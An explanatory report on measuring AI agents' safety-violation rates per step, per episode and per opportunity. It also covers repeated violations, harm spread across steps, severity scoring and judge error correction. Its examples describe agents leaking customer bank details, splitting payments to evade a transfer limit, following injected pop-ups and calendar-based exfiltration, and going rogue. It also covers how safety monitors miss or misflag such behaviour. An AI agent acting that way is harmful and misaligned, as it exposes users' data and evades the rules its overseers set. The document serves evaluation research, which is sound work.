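# Step-level and trajectory-level harm rates: counting safety violations in multi-step agent episodes

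## Steps, episodes and violations

An AI agent's harm rate is how often it breaks safety rules while carrying out tasks. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks, counts the violations in the records of those runs, and divides the count by the number of actions the agent took, the number of tasks it attempted, or the number of occasions on which it could have broken a rule. The unit is a single action in a step-level rate and a whole run in a trajectory-level rate. Developers use these rates to compare agents, check whether a safeguard works, and decide whether an agent is ready for release. Two evaluators using the same records can report very different rates, and may even disagree about which of two agents is safer.

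### What an agent does and what its log contains

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act through tools, which are functions the program makes available to the model, such as a file search, a database edit or an email client. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a loop. The agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant information from memory and proposes an action. If the action passes the program's checks, a tool executes it, which changes the environment, and the loop begins again.

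Suppose an office agent receives the following request. A customer, Ms Okafor, has written to say that she has moved, and the agent is to update her record and give the courier her new address. The company has two safety rules. The agent must get the user's approval before it changes a customer record, and it must not send a customer's bank details outside the company. The log of the run might look like this:

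| Step | Action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the shared folder for "Okafor" | Two files, a letter and an old invoice |
| 2 | Read the letter | The new address, and bank details for a refund |
| 3 | Read the customer record | The old address |
| 4 | Ask the user to approve the new address | The user's approval |
| 5 | Edit the address in the record | Confirmation from the database |
| 6 | Email the courier, with the letter attached | Confirmation from the mail server |

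The agent then reports that the job is done and stops. The courier now has the new address, and also Ms Okafor's bank details.

Real logs contain much more. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, list the minimum a log should contain: an identifier for the run, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, every tool call with its arguments, permission checks, outputs and errors, and any approval or takeover by a human overseer. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, leave the model's private reasoning out of their logs, partly because most deployed agents do not expose it. They store two versions of each tool result, the true one and the one the agent received, since an attacker may have altered it on the way. They also inspect the environment's final state.

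### The five terms

A *step* is one action by the agent, usually one tool call, with the response it receives. The office log has six steps. Not all evaluators count steps this way. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, count model turns, whereas *Fara-1.5* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, counts the agent's actions. The two counts differ when a model makes several tool calls at once. If it requests three files in one turn, that is one step when counting turns but three when counting actions.

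An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from the first step to the last. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for developers, calls this a trial. Because a model may behave differently each time, evaluators often run every task several times, so an evaluation can have many more episodes than tasks. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of steps in an episode. Many researchers use the word for the run itself, as does *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), and this causes few problems. "Trajectory-level" means judged or counted once per episode.

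A *violation* is an event in an episode that breaks a stated safety rule. The office log contains one, at step 6, which would be an ordinary email with an attachment if there were no stated rule about bank details.

An *opportunity* is a moment in an episode when a given safety rule applies and could be broken. The office log contains two. The first is at step 5, where the agent could have changed the record without approval but didn't, because it had asked at step 4. The second is at step 6, where it broke a rule by sending out bank details. Steps 1 to 4 present no opportunity under these rules, because reading a file or asking the user a question neither changes a record nor sends anything outside the company.

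Hospitals have long counted this way. WHO's *Hand Hygiene Technical Reference Manual* (2009) defines a hand hygiene opportunity as a moment during care when staff need clean hands to stop germs from spreading. The compliance rate is the share of observed opportunities at which staff cleaned their hands. An hour of paperwork does not improve a nurse's score, because it includes few opportunities.

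An agent can break some rules by doing nothing. If a rule requires the agent to tell the user when a tool has failed, the agent breaks it by staying silent, and no step in the log corresponds to that opportunity. *The impact of a hospital electronic prescribing and medication administration system* also counts omissions, defining an opportunity for error as a dose that staff gave or a dose that was due and that they wrongly omitted. A single dose could in theory contain more than one error, so the study's error rate was the percentage of opportunities with at least one. Under the definition used here, each opportunity belongs to one rule, so a step at which two rules apply counts as two opportunities.

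### Four rates

Let an evaluation consist of $N$ episodes. Episode $i$ has $T_i$ steps, $O_i$ opportunities and $V_i$ violations. The four basic rates are then:

$$\text{per-step rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i}$$

$$\text{per-episode rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{V_i \geq 1\}$$

$$\text{violations per episode} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i$$

$$\text{per-opportunity rate} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} V_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} O_i}$$

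$\mathbf{1}\{V_i \geq 1\}$ equals 1 if episode $i$ contains at least one violation and 0 otherwise. Treating the office log as a one-episode evaluation gives a per-step rate of 1/6 (about 17%), a per-episode rate of 100%, one violation per episode, and a per-opportunity rate of 50%.

The per-episode rate and the number of violations per episode are equal here, but they differ when an agent commits more than one violation in the same episode. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the per-episode rule, counting a trajectory as unsafe if at least one executed action violates an applicable safety criterion. A second violation in the same episode does not change this rate, but it raises the number of violations per episode, which can exceed one.

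Xu's survey defines a violation rate as the mean of $q_i$ over all tasks. This is the per-episode rate if $q_i$ is 0 or 1, and the number of violations per episode if $q_i$ is a count. For interventions by a human supervisor, the survey also gives a pooled rate, total interventions divided by total steps, which has the same form as the per-step rate above.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how far apart two such figures can be on one set of logs. The paper presents software that blocks tool calls forbidden by a written policy. As a baseline, Yu, Kim and Choi ran an airline customer-service agent through 250 simulated conversations with no blocking. The agent made 353 calls that changed a booking or other stored data, and 234 of these broke a clause of the policy. The violation rate is 66.3% per state-changing call, which is a reasonable stand-in for an opportunity, and the average is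 0.94 violations per simulation. At most 67.6% of the simulations can have contained a violation, because the agent completed the task without one in the other 32.4%, so the 0.94 should not be read as the share of conversations that went wrong.

A metric's name does not always indicate its unit. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, defines its "Unsafe Tool-call Rate" as the share of episodes that contain an unsafe tool call, not the share of tool calls that are unsafe.

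The labels also limit which rates an evaluator can compute. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of trajectories for testing safety judges, has one safe-or-unsafe verdict per trajectory and no labels for single steps. These verdicts are enough to compute a per-episode rate, but the other three formulas require a count of violations.

### Why chatbot tests did not raise the question

Safety tests for chatbots mostly had a simpler structure. Anthropic describes a single-turn test as a prompt, a response and some logic for grading the response. Early safety tests followed this pattern, with one prompt, one answer and one label per test case. Feng and colleagues note that these tests assessed whether the text of an answer complied with an unsafe request or refused it.

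In the notation above, every case has $T_i = 1$ and $O_i = 1$, and $V_i$ is either 0 or 1. All four formulas then reduce to the number of harmful answers divided by the number of prompts. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 15 of 500 prompts, its harm rate is 3% whether the evaluator counts the prompts as steps, episodes or opportunities.

For agents, rates calculated with these three denominators diverge because episodes differ in length. The trajectories in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 305 computer tasks, run from 5 to 149 steps, with a mean of 55.1. Part of this variation comes from the tasks. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compares 19 coding agents and finds that all of them take more steps on harder tasks.

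The rest comes from the agents themselves. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven models the same 100 tasks, with five runs per task and a limit of 1,000 steps per run. The median run took 33 steps for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 166 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The actual spread may be somewhat wider, because the researchers discarded and repeated 84 runs that hit a step or token limit, 55 of them by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

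An evaluator can set a step budget, the largest number of steps allowed in one episode, but the agent decides when to stop within that budget. The agent therefore helps determine the denominator, which in a chatbot test the evaluator fixes by choosing the prompts. An agent that stops early also has fewer chances to go wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which examines the quality of single steps in 1,000 trajectories, reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had the lowest success rate over whole trajectories but a relatively high share of correct steps. On difficult tasks it tended to give up early, before further errors could accumulate. These errors concern the quality of the work rather than safety, but the same thing can happen with violations.

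*Beyond Resolution Rates* finds that, on tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps than the unsuccessful ones. An evaluator therefore cannot simply treat long runs as a mark of a bad agent. The user may want this persistence, but it also brings the agent to more points where a rule applies.

### Agents A and B

The rest of this report uses a made-up comparison as an example. Agents A and B each attempt the same 100 office tasks once, under the same safety rules. To keep the arithmetic simple, every episode of A lasts 10 steps and every episode of B lasts 50.

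| Count | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Steps per episode | 10 | 50 |
| Steps in total | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Opportunities | 100 | 250 |
| Violations | 20 | 50 |
| Episodes with exactly one violation | 20 | 30 |
| Episodes with exactly two violations | 0 | 10 |
| Episodes with at least one violation | 20 | 40 |
| Tasks completed | 25 | 80 |

The gap in length between A and B is plausible, since it is about the same as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose median run took 160 steps in tests by Vrdoljak and colleagues. However, those two models earned similar scores, while A and B differ widely in how much of the work they finish.

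In this example, B takes five times as many steps as A but has only two and a half times as many opportunities to violate a rule. This is plausible for office work, where only some actions, such as edits and emails, fall under a rule, and an agent in a longer episode may spend much of the extra time reading files and checking results.

Suppose a company has to choose the safer of the two agents for its office, and all the violations are equally serious. B committed more violations than A, and in more of its episodes, but it also took more steps, had more opportunities to commit violations, and completed more than three times as many tasks.

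## Deciding what counts as one violation

All four rates start from a count of violations, and the same log can yield different counts depending on what the evaluator treats as one violation. Suppose a filter had stopped the office agent's email to the courier before it left the company. The log would still contain a violation if the rule forbids trying to send bank details, but not if it only forbids the details getting out. Before counting, the evaluator has to decide which of these the rule forbids and how to treat repeated violations, harm that builds up over several steps, and violations that differ in length or severity.

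### Attempted, executed and effective violations

An agent *attempts* a violation when it issues a call that would break a rule. The violation is *executed* if the tool carries out the call, and *effective* if the harm follows. If the filter blocks the office agent's email, the agent has only attempted a violation. If the mail server sends the email but it bounces because the address does not exist, the violation is executed but not effective. Any set of logs therefore contains at least as many attempted violations as executed ones, and at least as many executed as effective.

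Published studies count violations differently, sometimes under the same metric name. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tests agents with add-on packages of instructions and images designed to mislead them. Its "attack success rate" includes any unauthorised dangerous operation that the agent submits to a tool, even if a safeguard then blocks it. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android phones, uses the same term but counts both partly and fully completed harmful actions. The paper's rationale is that an agent that has taken a critical step towards the harm has already departed from what the user wanted. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, an attack succeeds only if the attacker's goal is met when the episode ends.

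*ANGLER* also measures how often agents engage with the malicious content. Agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases but fulfilled the attacker's goal in only 17.1%, since an agent may click a pop-up and later stop following it. Engagement is a looser measure than an attempted violation, because clicking a pop-up does not necessarily break a rule.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, designed an experiment to distinguish attempts from effects. The rules of their simulated bank banned transfers over $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. They gave the same requests to two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, under three conditions. In the text-only condition, the model had no tools. In "Hard World", it had a transfer tool, and the software blocked forbidden transfers. In "Soft World",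 the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through. The requests came in five groups of 50. One group was a baseline, and the others reframed the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed special authority or described an emergency.

Without tools, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the policy. With tools, it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the group. For requests that required arithmetic, it attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases and completed them in 41%. Yu and colleagues conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the unsafe transfers, and that an evaluator who counts only effects will underestimate the risk.

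These two figures are weak evidence for the conclusion, though it is reasonable in general. The 82% comes from Hard World and the 41% from Soft World, where the software blocked nothing, so blocking cannot explain the gap. The denominator may explain it instead. The comparison has a stated sample size of 100, but each condition had only 50 requests per group. If Llama 3.1 attempted 41 forbidden transfers in each world, and only the 41 in Soft World went through, dividing by all 100 runs would give exactly 82% and 41%. In that case, every attempt in Soft World succeeded. This is an inference from the published percentages, but it shows why an evaluator should take both counts from the same runs, with the same safeguards on.

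Counting attempts is better for questions about the agent itself. A company that plans to put a model behind its own filter cares what the model tries to do, because the filter used in the test may be better or worse than its own. Counting effects is better for a company that wants to know how often a finished product will leak customer data.

A safeguard can raise the count of attempts, because a blocked agent may try again. A count of effects can miss harm that arrives by an unexpected route. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including email, from an office agent running on GPT-4o mini. The benchmark's attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%, but in one of the 55 defended episodes the agent still reached the attacker by adding the attacker's address to a calendar event. The benchmark scored that episode as safe because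 it checked for an email.

### Repeated violations

A monitor is a program that follows an episode step by step and checks it against a rule. The simplest kind stops at the first violation, which is enough to calculate a per-episode rate but misses any repeat violations of the rule in the same episode.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEMANIP*, explain this limit with a rule that a robot's grip on an object must stay stable from grasp to release. Their monitor for this rule starts in an idle state and moves to a waiting state when a grasp begins. If the robot releases the object cleanly, the monitor returns to idle. If the grip becomes unstable first, the monitor moves to a rejecting state and stays there, so it cannot record whether the robot regains its grip, how long the instability lasts, or whether it happens again.

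To solve this, Huang and colleagues pair each rule with a recovery condition, which defines when the robot is back in a state where the rule can apply again. When the robot meets the condition, the monitor resets to its starting state. This lets it count repeated violations and recoveries and measure the time spent in violation.

The choice of recovery condition can greatly affect the violation count. Suppose an agent emails the same password to the same outside address at each of steps 11 to 15 in a 20-step episode, and nobody changes the password before the episode ends.

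| Monitor | Violations | Steps in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the first violation | 1 | Not recorded |
| Resets after each email | 5 | 5 |
| Resets when someone changes the password | 1 | 10 |

The per-episode rate is 100% in every row. The per-step rate is 25% if the monitor resets after each email and 5% otherwise.

The best rule depends on how much harm each repetition adds. The first email gives the password away, and four more to the same address do little further damage. Five emails to five different people would be worse, because each lets another person misuse the password. An evaluator could count emails that disclose the same information to the same recipient as one violation and count all others separately. Deleting five files would count as five violations, since each deletion destroys a different file.

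The evaluator should count opportunities by the same rule as violations. If the five emails count as one violation but five opportunities, the per-opportunity rate is 20%, even though the agent broke the safety rule every time it could. The rate can exceed 100% when several violations count against a single opportunity. In *SAFEMANIP*'s cross-contamination category, one contact with raw food can lead to several violations before cleaning, and Huang and colleagues recorded between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per trigger.

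Merging repeats also affects the comparison of agents A and B. Ten of B's episodes contain two violations. If the second always repeats the first, merging them reduces B's total from 50 to 40 and its violations per episode from 0.5 to 0.4. A has no episode with two violations, so its figures stay at 20 and 0.2. The share of episodes with at least one violation does not change for either agent.

Some evaluations count repeated violations differently depending on the type. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had eight models navigate a simulated city as delivery agents. If an agent stays in contact with a pedestrian or an object, the simulator may count several collisions. A patch of oil or water counts once, and can count again only after the agent has moved more than 4.5 metres away. Each time an agent leaves the pavement for the road, the simulator counts one violation, however long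 the agent stays there. In the hardest setting, the agents averaged 40.7 collisions, 1.8 encounters with hazards and 0.2 traffic violations per episode. Some of the 200-fold difference between collisions and traffic violations may come from the counting rules rather than the agents' behaviour.

*RecreationWorld* (2026), which tests computer-use agents for cheating, counts every forbidden operation separately, whether it succeeds, fails or is blocked, and reports the mean number per trajectory. One agent that retries a blocked download ten times therefore adds as much to the count as ten agents that each try once. This helps measure persistence, but readers who want to know how many runs involved cheating also need the per-episode rate.

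### Harm spread over several steps

Sometimes no step looks unsafe by itself. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to someone outside the organisation. Each step is ordinary office work, but the sequence leaks confidential information.

An evaluator who labels all three steps unsafe gets a per-step rate of 100%, while one who labels only the email unsafe gets 33%. An evaluator who judges each step in isolation could get 0%, even though the information has leaked.

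*Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, labels a step harmful if it directly carries out an attack or is harmful in itself. According to the study, labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful confuses the purpose of the task with the harmfulness of each action, and makes it hard to tell when a safeguard should step in. The study also notes that the remaining steps are not necessarily free of risk, and that labelling preparation as benign may understate its risk.

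*DreamGuard* (2026), which develops a safeguard that checks actions before they run, labels the earliest action that crosses the safety boundary, given the evidence in the trajectory. In the example, this is the email. If the agent had stopped after reading and summarising the file, no information would have left the organisation. The evaluator should therefore record one violation, at the third step.

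*StepSafe* (2026) marks three moments in an unsafe trajectory: the first sign of concrete intent or preparation, the crossing of the boundary, and the harm itself. It specifies that harmless information gathering does not count as a crossing, whatever the agent does later. In the example, the crossing and the harm both occur at the email, but they can also happen at different steps. An agent might break a rule by giving an outsider access to an empty folder, then move a confidential file into it ten steps later. An evaluator who counts executed violations would place the violation at the step where the agent grants access, while one who counts effects would place it where the agent moves the file. Both would be counting the same leak, though moving the file may also break a separate rule.

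Labelling the email as the violation works only if the annotator knows what the agent read earlier. *CORA* (2026), which studies safeguards for phone agents, gives annotators the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. Withholding later steps prevents them from judging a harmless action to be a violation in hindsight. But an annotator who also can't see the earlier steps can catch the leak only if the summary is recognisably confidential.

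In a similar case from the bank experiment, Yu and colleagues asked for a transfer of $2,000 in Soft World, and the agent proposed two transfers and then made two of $1,000 each. Both were within the limit, but together they broke the ban on splitting payments. A program that checks only the size of each transfer would count no violations, and one that flags both transfers would count two. The sensible count is one, at the second transfer, because the first would have been allowed if the agent had stopped there. The agent's stated plan was a warning sign, but not yet a completed violation.

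An episode may contain several separate violations. *HINTBench* (2026), which covers safety failures that arise without an attacker, labels each trajectory safe or unsafe and lists the risky steps in each unsafe trajectory, with a risk type for each step. The number of risky steps is not always the number of violations, because two steps may contribute to the same harm. To count violations, the evaluator also needs to record which steps are part of the same one.

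In some episodes, no single step is clearly the violation. An agent might answer a series of questions from an outsider, each time revealing a small detail about a customer, until the outsider can work out who the customer is. Reasonable people could disagree about which answer went too far. When *DreamGuard* cannot reliably identify the step, it keeps the unsafe label for the trajectory and leaves the case out of its step-level timing measures. An evaluator can similarly include the episode in the per-episode rate without assigning the violation to a particular step. The violation should still enter the total count, since otherwise the per-step rate will be too low.

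### Duration and severity

A count of violations doesn't distinguish one that lasts a moment from one that lasts for the rest of the episode. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long violations last in simulated robot tasks. It tested 24 policies, which are models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, LIBERO (mostly tabletop tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen tasks). Each control step lasts a twentieth of a second.

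Violations of the 200-newton force limit were very brief. Among episodes that exceeded the limit, the longest continuous violation in each had a median length of one step on LIBERO and four on RoboCasa-365. Other violations lasted longer. The medians were 42 and 47 steps when a robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 millimetres out of place, and 24 and 57 steps when it tilted an object too far while carrying it.

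Duration is a poor measure of harm here. A blow lasting a twentieth of a second can break a glass, while a salt shaker can stay slightly out of place indefinitely without hurting anyone. If an evaluator added up the steps in violation, the misplaced salt shaker would count about 40 times as much as the blow. For software agents, duration matters more for some violations than others. An email leaks a secret in one step, whereas a database left open to the public becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open.

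Ignoring brief violations is also risky, because a real collision can be over within one step. Fan and colleagues recounted their results, including force violations only when the force exceeded the limit for at least two consecutive steps. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% of those on RoboCasa-365. The rule has some justification, because the simulator's force readings for short impacts are partly artefacts of how it calculates contact.

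The same study includes a measure of severity based on how far the robot exceeds a limit. For a quantity with limit $\tau$, a severe level $s$ and a peak value $x$, the severity is:

$$d = \min\left(1, \frac{\max(0, x-\tau)}{s-\tau}\right)$$

For contact force, $\tau$ is 200 newtons and $s$ is 400. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, a force of 300 scores 0.5, and any force of 400 or more scores 1. Each episode gets the score of its worst violation, or zero if it has none, and a policy's index is the mean score over all episodes.

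The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. On RoboCasa-365, the policy GR00T-N1.5 broke at least one rule in 59.3% of episodes, compared with 55.9% for the policy π0. But π0 had the higher severity index, 0.318 compared with 0.268, because its violations tended to be deeper.

Most violations by office agents have no physical magnitude, so an evaluator has to grade them by their consequences. Owiredu-Ashley proposes a scale with seven levels:

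| Level | Worst outcome in the episode |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | The agent attempted a harmful action, but a control blocked it |
| L2 | A reversible action that affected only the user |
| L3 | An irreversible action that affected only the user |
| L4 | An effect on another party, an external address or shared data |
| L5 | An expansion of privileges, such as giving an outsider access to a file |
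| L6 | A chain of completed harmful actions of increasing severity |

The scale separates blocked attempts from completed actions, so the evaluator does not have to either discard attempts or treat them as equal to real harm. But the levels are ranks and do not indicate how much worse one is than another, so an average level of 2.5 would have no clear meaning.

Owiredu-Ashley used the scale to test spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions. With GPT-4o mini, spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40% in 50 episodes per condition, but the number of episodes at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. This difference is too small to show that the defence makes the worst outcomes more likely, but the success rate alone would have given no reason to investigate.

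Instead of grading an episode by its worst action, an evaluator can add up all its violations and give serious ones more weight. To compare how well models perform with more or less reasoning, Xu and colleagues use the following penalty, where $C$, $H$ and $V$ are the total numbers of collisions, hazard encounters and traffic violations over $N$ episodes:

$$\text{penalty per episode} = \frac{C + H + 10V}{N}$$

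They state that the weight of ten is a choice, not an estimate of physical harm, and they report no results for other weights. With the averages given earlier, the penalty is about 44 points per episode, of which collisions contribute 92% and traffic violations 4%. At a weight of 100, traffic violations would contribute about 30%. The result also depends heavily on the decision to count sustained contact repeatedly. Since all collisions have a weight of one, being hit by a car adds no more to the penalty than brushing against a pedestrian. Being hit by a car also ends the episode, so the agent receives no further penalty points.

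Suppose the office agent's evaluator gives one point for an unapproved edit of a customer record and ten points for an email that discloses bank details. The table compares the three ways of scoring an episode, using four possible episodes.

| Episode | Yes/no label | Maximum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unapproved edit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve unapproved edits | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| One email with bank details | 1 | 10 | 10 |
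| Twelve unapproved edits and one email with bank details | 1 | 10 | 22 |

The yes/no label scores all four episodes the same because it records neither the number of violations nor their severity. The maximum distinguishes the leaks from the edits but ignores repetition, so an agent that has already leaked bank details can make any number of unapproved edits without changing its score.

The weighted sum gives all four episodes different scores, but it doesn't show which violations produced each score. A score of 12 could come from twelve edits or from one leak and two edits. The weighted sum also ranks twelve edits as worse than a leak, which many companies would dispute. That ranking reverses if the leak has a weight above 12, or if the evaluator counts the twelve edits as one violation because they all changed the same record.

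## Labelling steps and episodes, and the errors judges add

After deciding what counts as a violation, an evaluator has to find the violations in the logs. The evaluator can use a rule written in code, a step judge, which labels one step at a time, or a trajectory judge, which labels a whole episode. A judge can be a person, but large evaluations often use a language model because reading thousands of steps by hand is slow. All of these methods make mistakes, and some mistakes make agents with long episodes look more dangerous than they are.

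### What each method can see

A rule check compares a tool call's arguments, or the state of the system afterwards, with a condition written in advance. For the office agent, a program could search every outgoing email for the customer's account number. This takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it catches only what the program's author anticipated, so it would miss an account number in a scanned letter.

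*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* uses rule checks where tool arguments, results or state changes determine the verdict, and a language model where the verdict depends on the meaning of a request or piece of content. The model receives the request, the visible history and the tool arguments, but not the agent's hidden reasoning or the run's experimental condition, since knowing the condition could bias its verdict.

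A step judge usually sees the current step and the steps before it. It can run while the agent works, and its labels can be used to count violations, but it cannot use anything that happens later. A trajectory judge can use the whole record, but a single verdict of "unsafe" doesn't show how many violations occurred.

Both depend on the log, which may not show the harm. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared a trajectory judge with a state judge, which could inspect the files, accounts and settings that the agent left behind but could not see the trajectory. Across three sets of computer tasks, 127 episodes contained real harm and received a verdict from both judges:

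| | Trajectory judge caught it | Trajectory judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge caught it | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The state judge did better when the agent's actions looked routine in the log, but in one episode it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. It also often missed cases where the agent obeyed a malicious instruction without changing anything.

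Flagging an episode when either judge flags it would catch 86% of the harms, compared with 60% for the trajectory judge alone, but it would also raise false alarms from 6 to 15 among the 86 episodes that people had labelled harmless. Giving one judge both sources of evidence worked less well, partly because that judge investigated less. It averaged 12.6 tool calls on the same 150 episodes, compared with 24.1 for the state judge.

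### How false alarms accumulate

Suppose a step judge wrongly flags a safe step with probability $a$, and the evaluator counts an episode as unsafe if the judge flags any of its steps. A clean episode of $T$ steps then escapes only if the judge passes every step. If the judge's errors are independent, this happens with probability $(1-a)^T$, so:

$$P(\text{clean episode flagged}) = 1-(1-a)^T$$

| False-alarm rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
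|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

Even if agents A and B never broke a rule, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would give them per-episode violation rates of 9.6% and 39.5%, respectively. B would look about four times as dangerous only because its episodes are longer.

The judge's false alarms also distort the comparison between A and B. If the judge catches every true violation, A's per-episode rate rises from 20% to 27.6% and B's from 40% to 63.7%, so the gap grows from 20 to 36 percentage points. The per-step rates rise by about one point each, from 2% to 3% for A and from 1% to 2% for B. False alarms do not accumulate with episode length in a per-step rate, but about half of the steps flagged in B's episodes would be false alarms.

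Real errors are rarely independent. With a 1% false-alarm rate and 50 steps, the share of clean episodes flagged could range from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same few episodes, to 50%, if no episode contains more than one. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a step judge, flagged 239 of 321 safe steps when the history contained a tag that the benchmark's attacks put around injected text, but only 2 of 547 safe steps without the tag. Rewording the tag in a smaller experiment lowered the false-alarm rate by 17 percentage points, so the tag explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. False alarms can cluster in an episode because a tag that remains in the history can trigger one at every later step. An evaluator should therefore measure false alarms on clean episodes of the same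 length as the agent's, instead of relying on a formula that assumes independent errors.

It also matters whether a false-alarm rate refers to steps or episodes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, using honest episodes that averaged about 62 actions. The monitor caught 79% of attacks when it was allowed to flag 1% of honest actions, but 43% when it was allowed to flag only 1% of honest episodes. The two sets of attacks differed slightly (74 in one and 70 in the other), but this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

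Some models are much worse step judges than others. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested how well models find errors in reasoning traces, and flagged a trace if the model objected to any step. The share of sound traces that passed ranged from 17.8% for DeepSeek's deepseek-v4flash to 96.7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

### Correcting a measured rate

An evaluator who knows how often a judge errs can correct the measured rate. *Sensitivity*, $s$, is the share of unsafe cases that the judge flags, and *specificity*, $c$, is the share of safe cases that it passes. If the true rate is $\pi$, the measured rate $p$ consists of correct flags and false alarms:

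$$p = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for $\pi$, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $c$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known labels that the judge also labels.

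For agent A, the measured rate is 27.6%, the sensitivity is 100% and the specificity is 90.4%, so the formula gives the true rate of 20%. For B, the specificity over a whole episode is only 60.5%, and the formula corrects the measured 63.7% to the true rate of 40%. But if the evaluator calibrates the judge on A and uses the same figures for B, B's corrected rate is 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on each, and here the difference in episode length alone violates that assumption.

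The calibration must also use the same unit as the rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer transaction agents, combines a sensitivity of about 0.2 for failure patterns with a rate measured per turn. Because these units differ, the paper describes its estimate that the judge undercounts failures three- to sixfold as only a rough illustration.

The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, $s+c-1$, is close to zero, which happens when the judge flags safe and unsafe cases almost equally often. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 108 episodes in which a coding agent went rogue and 108 clean ones. A guard made of 847 text-matching rules flagged 86.1% of the rogue episodes and 77.8% of the clean ones. Its denominator is therefore 0.083, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate would move the corrected rate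 by 12 points. Another guard flagged 24.1% of rogue episodes and 25.0% of clean ones, which makes the denominator negative and the corrected rate meaningless.

A measured rate of 0% is also hard to correct. It may mean that the agent committed no violations or that the judge cannot recognise them. *Catching One in Five* concludes that only independent data, such as human labels, can distinguish the two.

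Human labels are imperfect too. *HINTBench* kept only trajectories that all three annotators accepted, which removes unclear cases. A judge calibrated on such a set will probably seem more accurate than it is on ordinary logs.

### Finding the unsafe step

Researchers often score judges with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, with *recall*, another name for sensitivity:

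$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1, although some papers multiply it by 100. *HINTBench* used it to compare three tasks on 536 synthetic trajectories. The judge had to decide whether a trajectory was unsafe, find the risky steps, and choose the type of each risk from a list of twelve. The episode score is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe trajectories.

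| Judge | Episode verdict | Finding the step | Finding the step and naming the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0 | 89.6 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.3 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1 | 58.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.4 | 52.3 | 33.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off, got the highest score for finding the step and naming the risk, 37.9. Newer models may do better. Part of the drop comes from having to name the risk, which people also found difficult. But models lost about 20 points when they only had to find the step, while people lost between one and two. The human scores are an upper bound, because the people tested had trained alongside the annotators.

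The scoring was lenient because it counted any answer within three steps of the true one as correct. That is a seven-step window, and the average trajectory has 24 steps.

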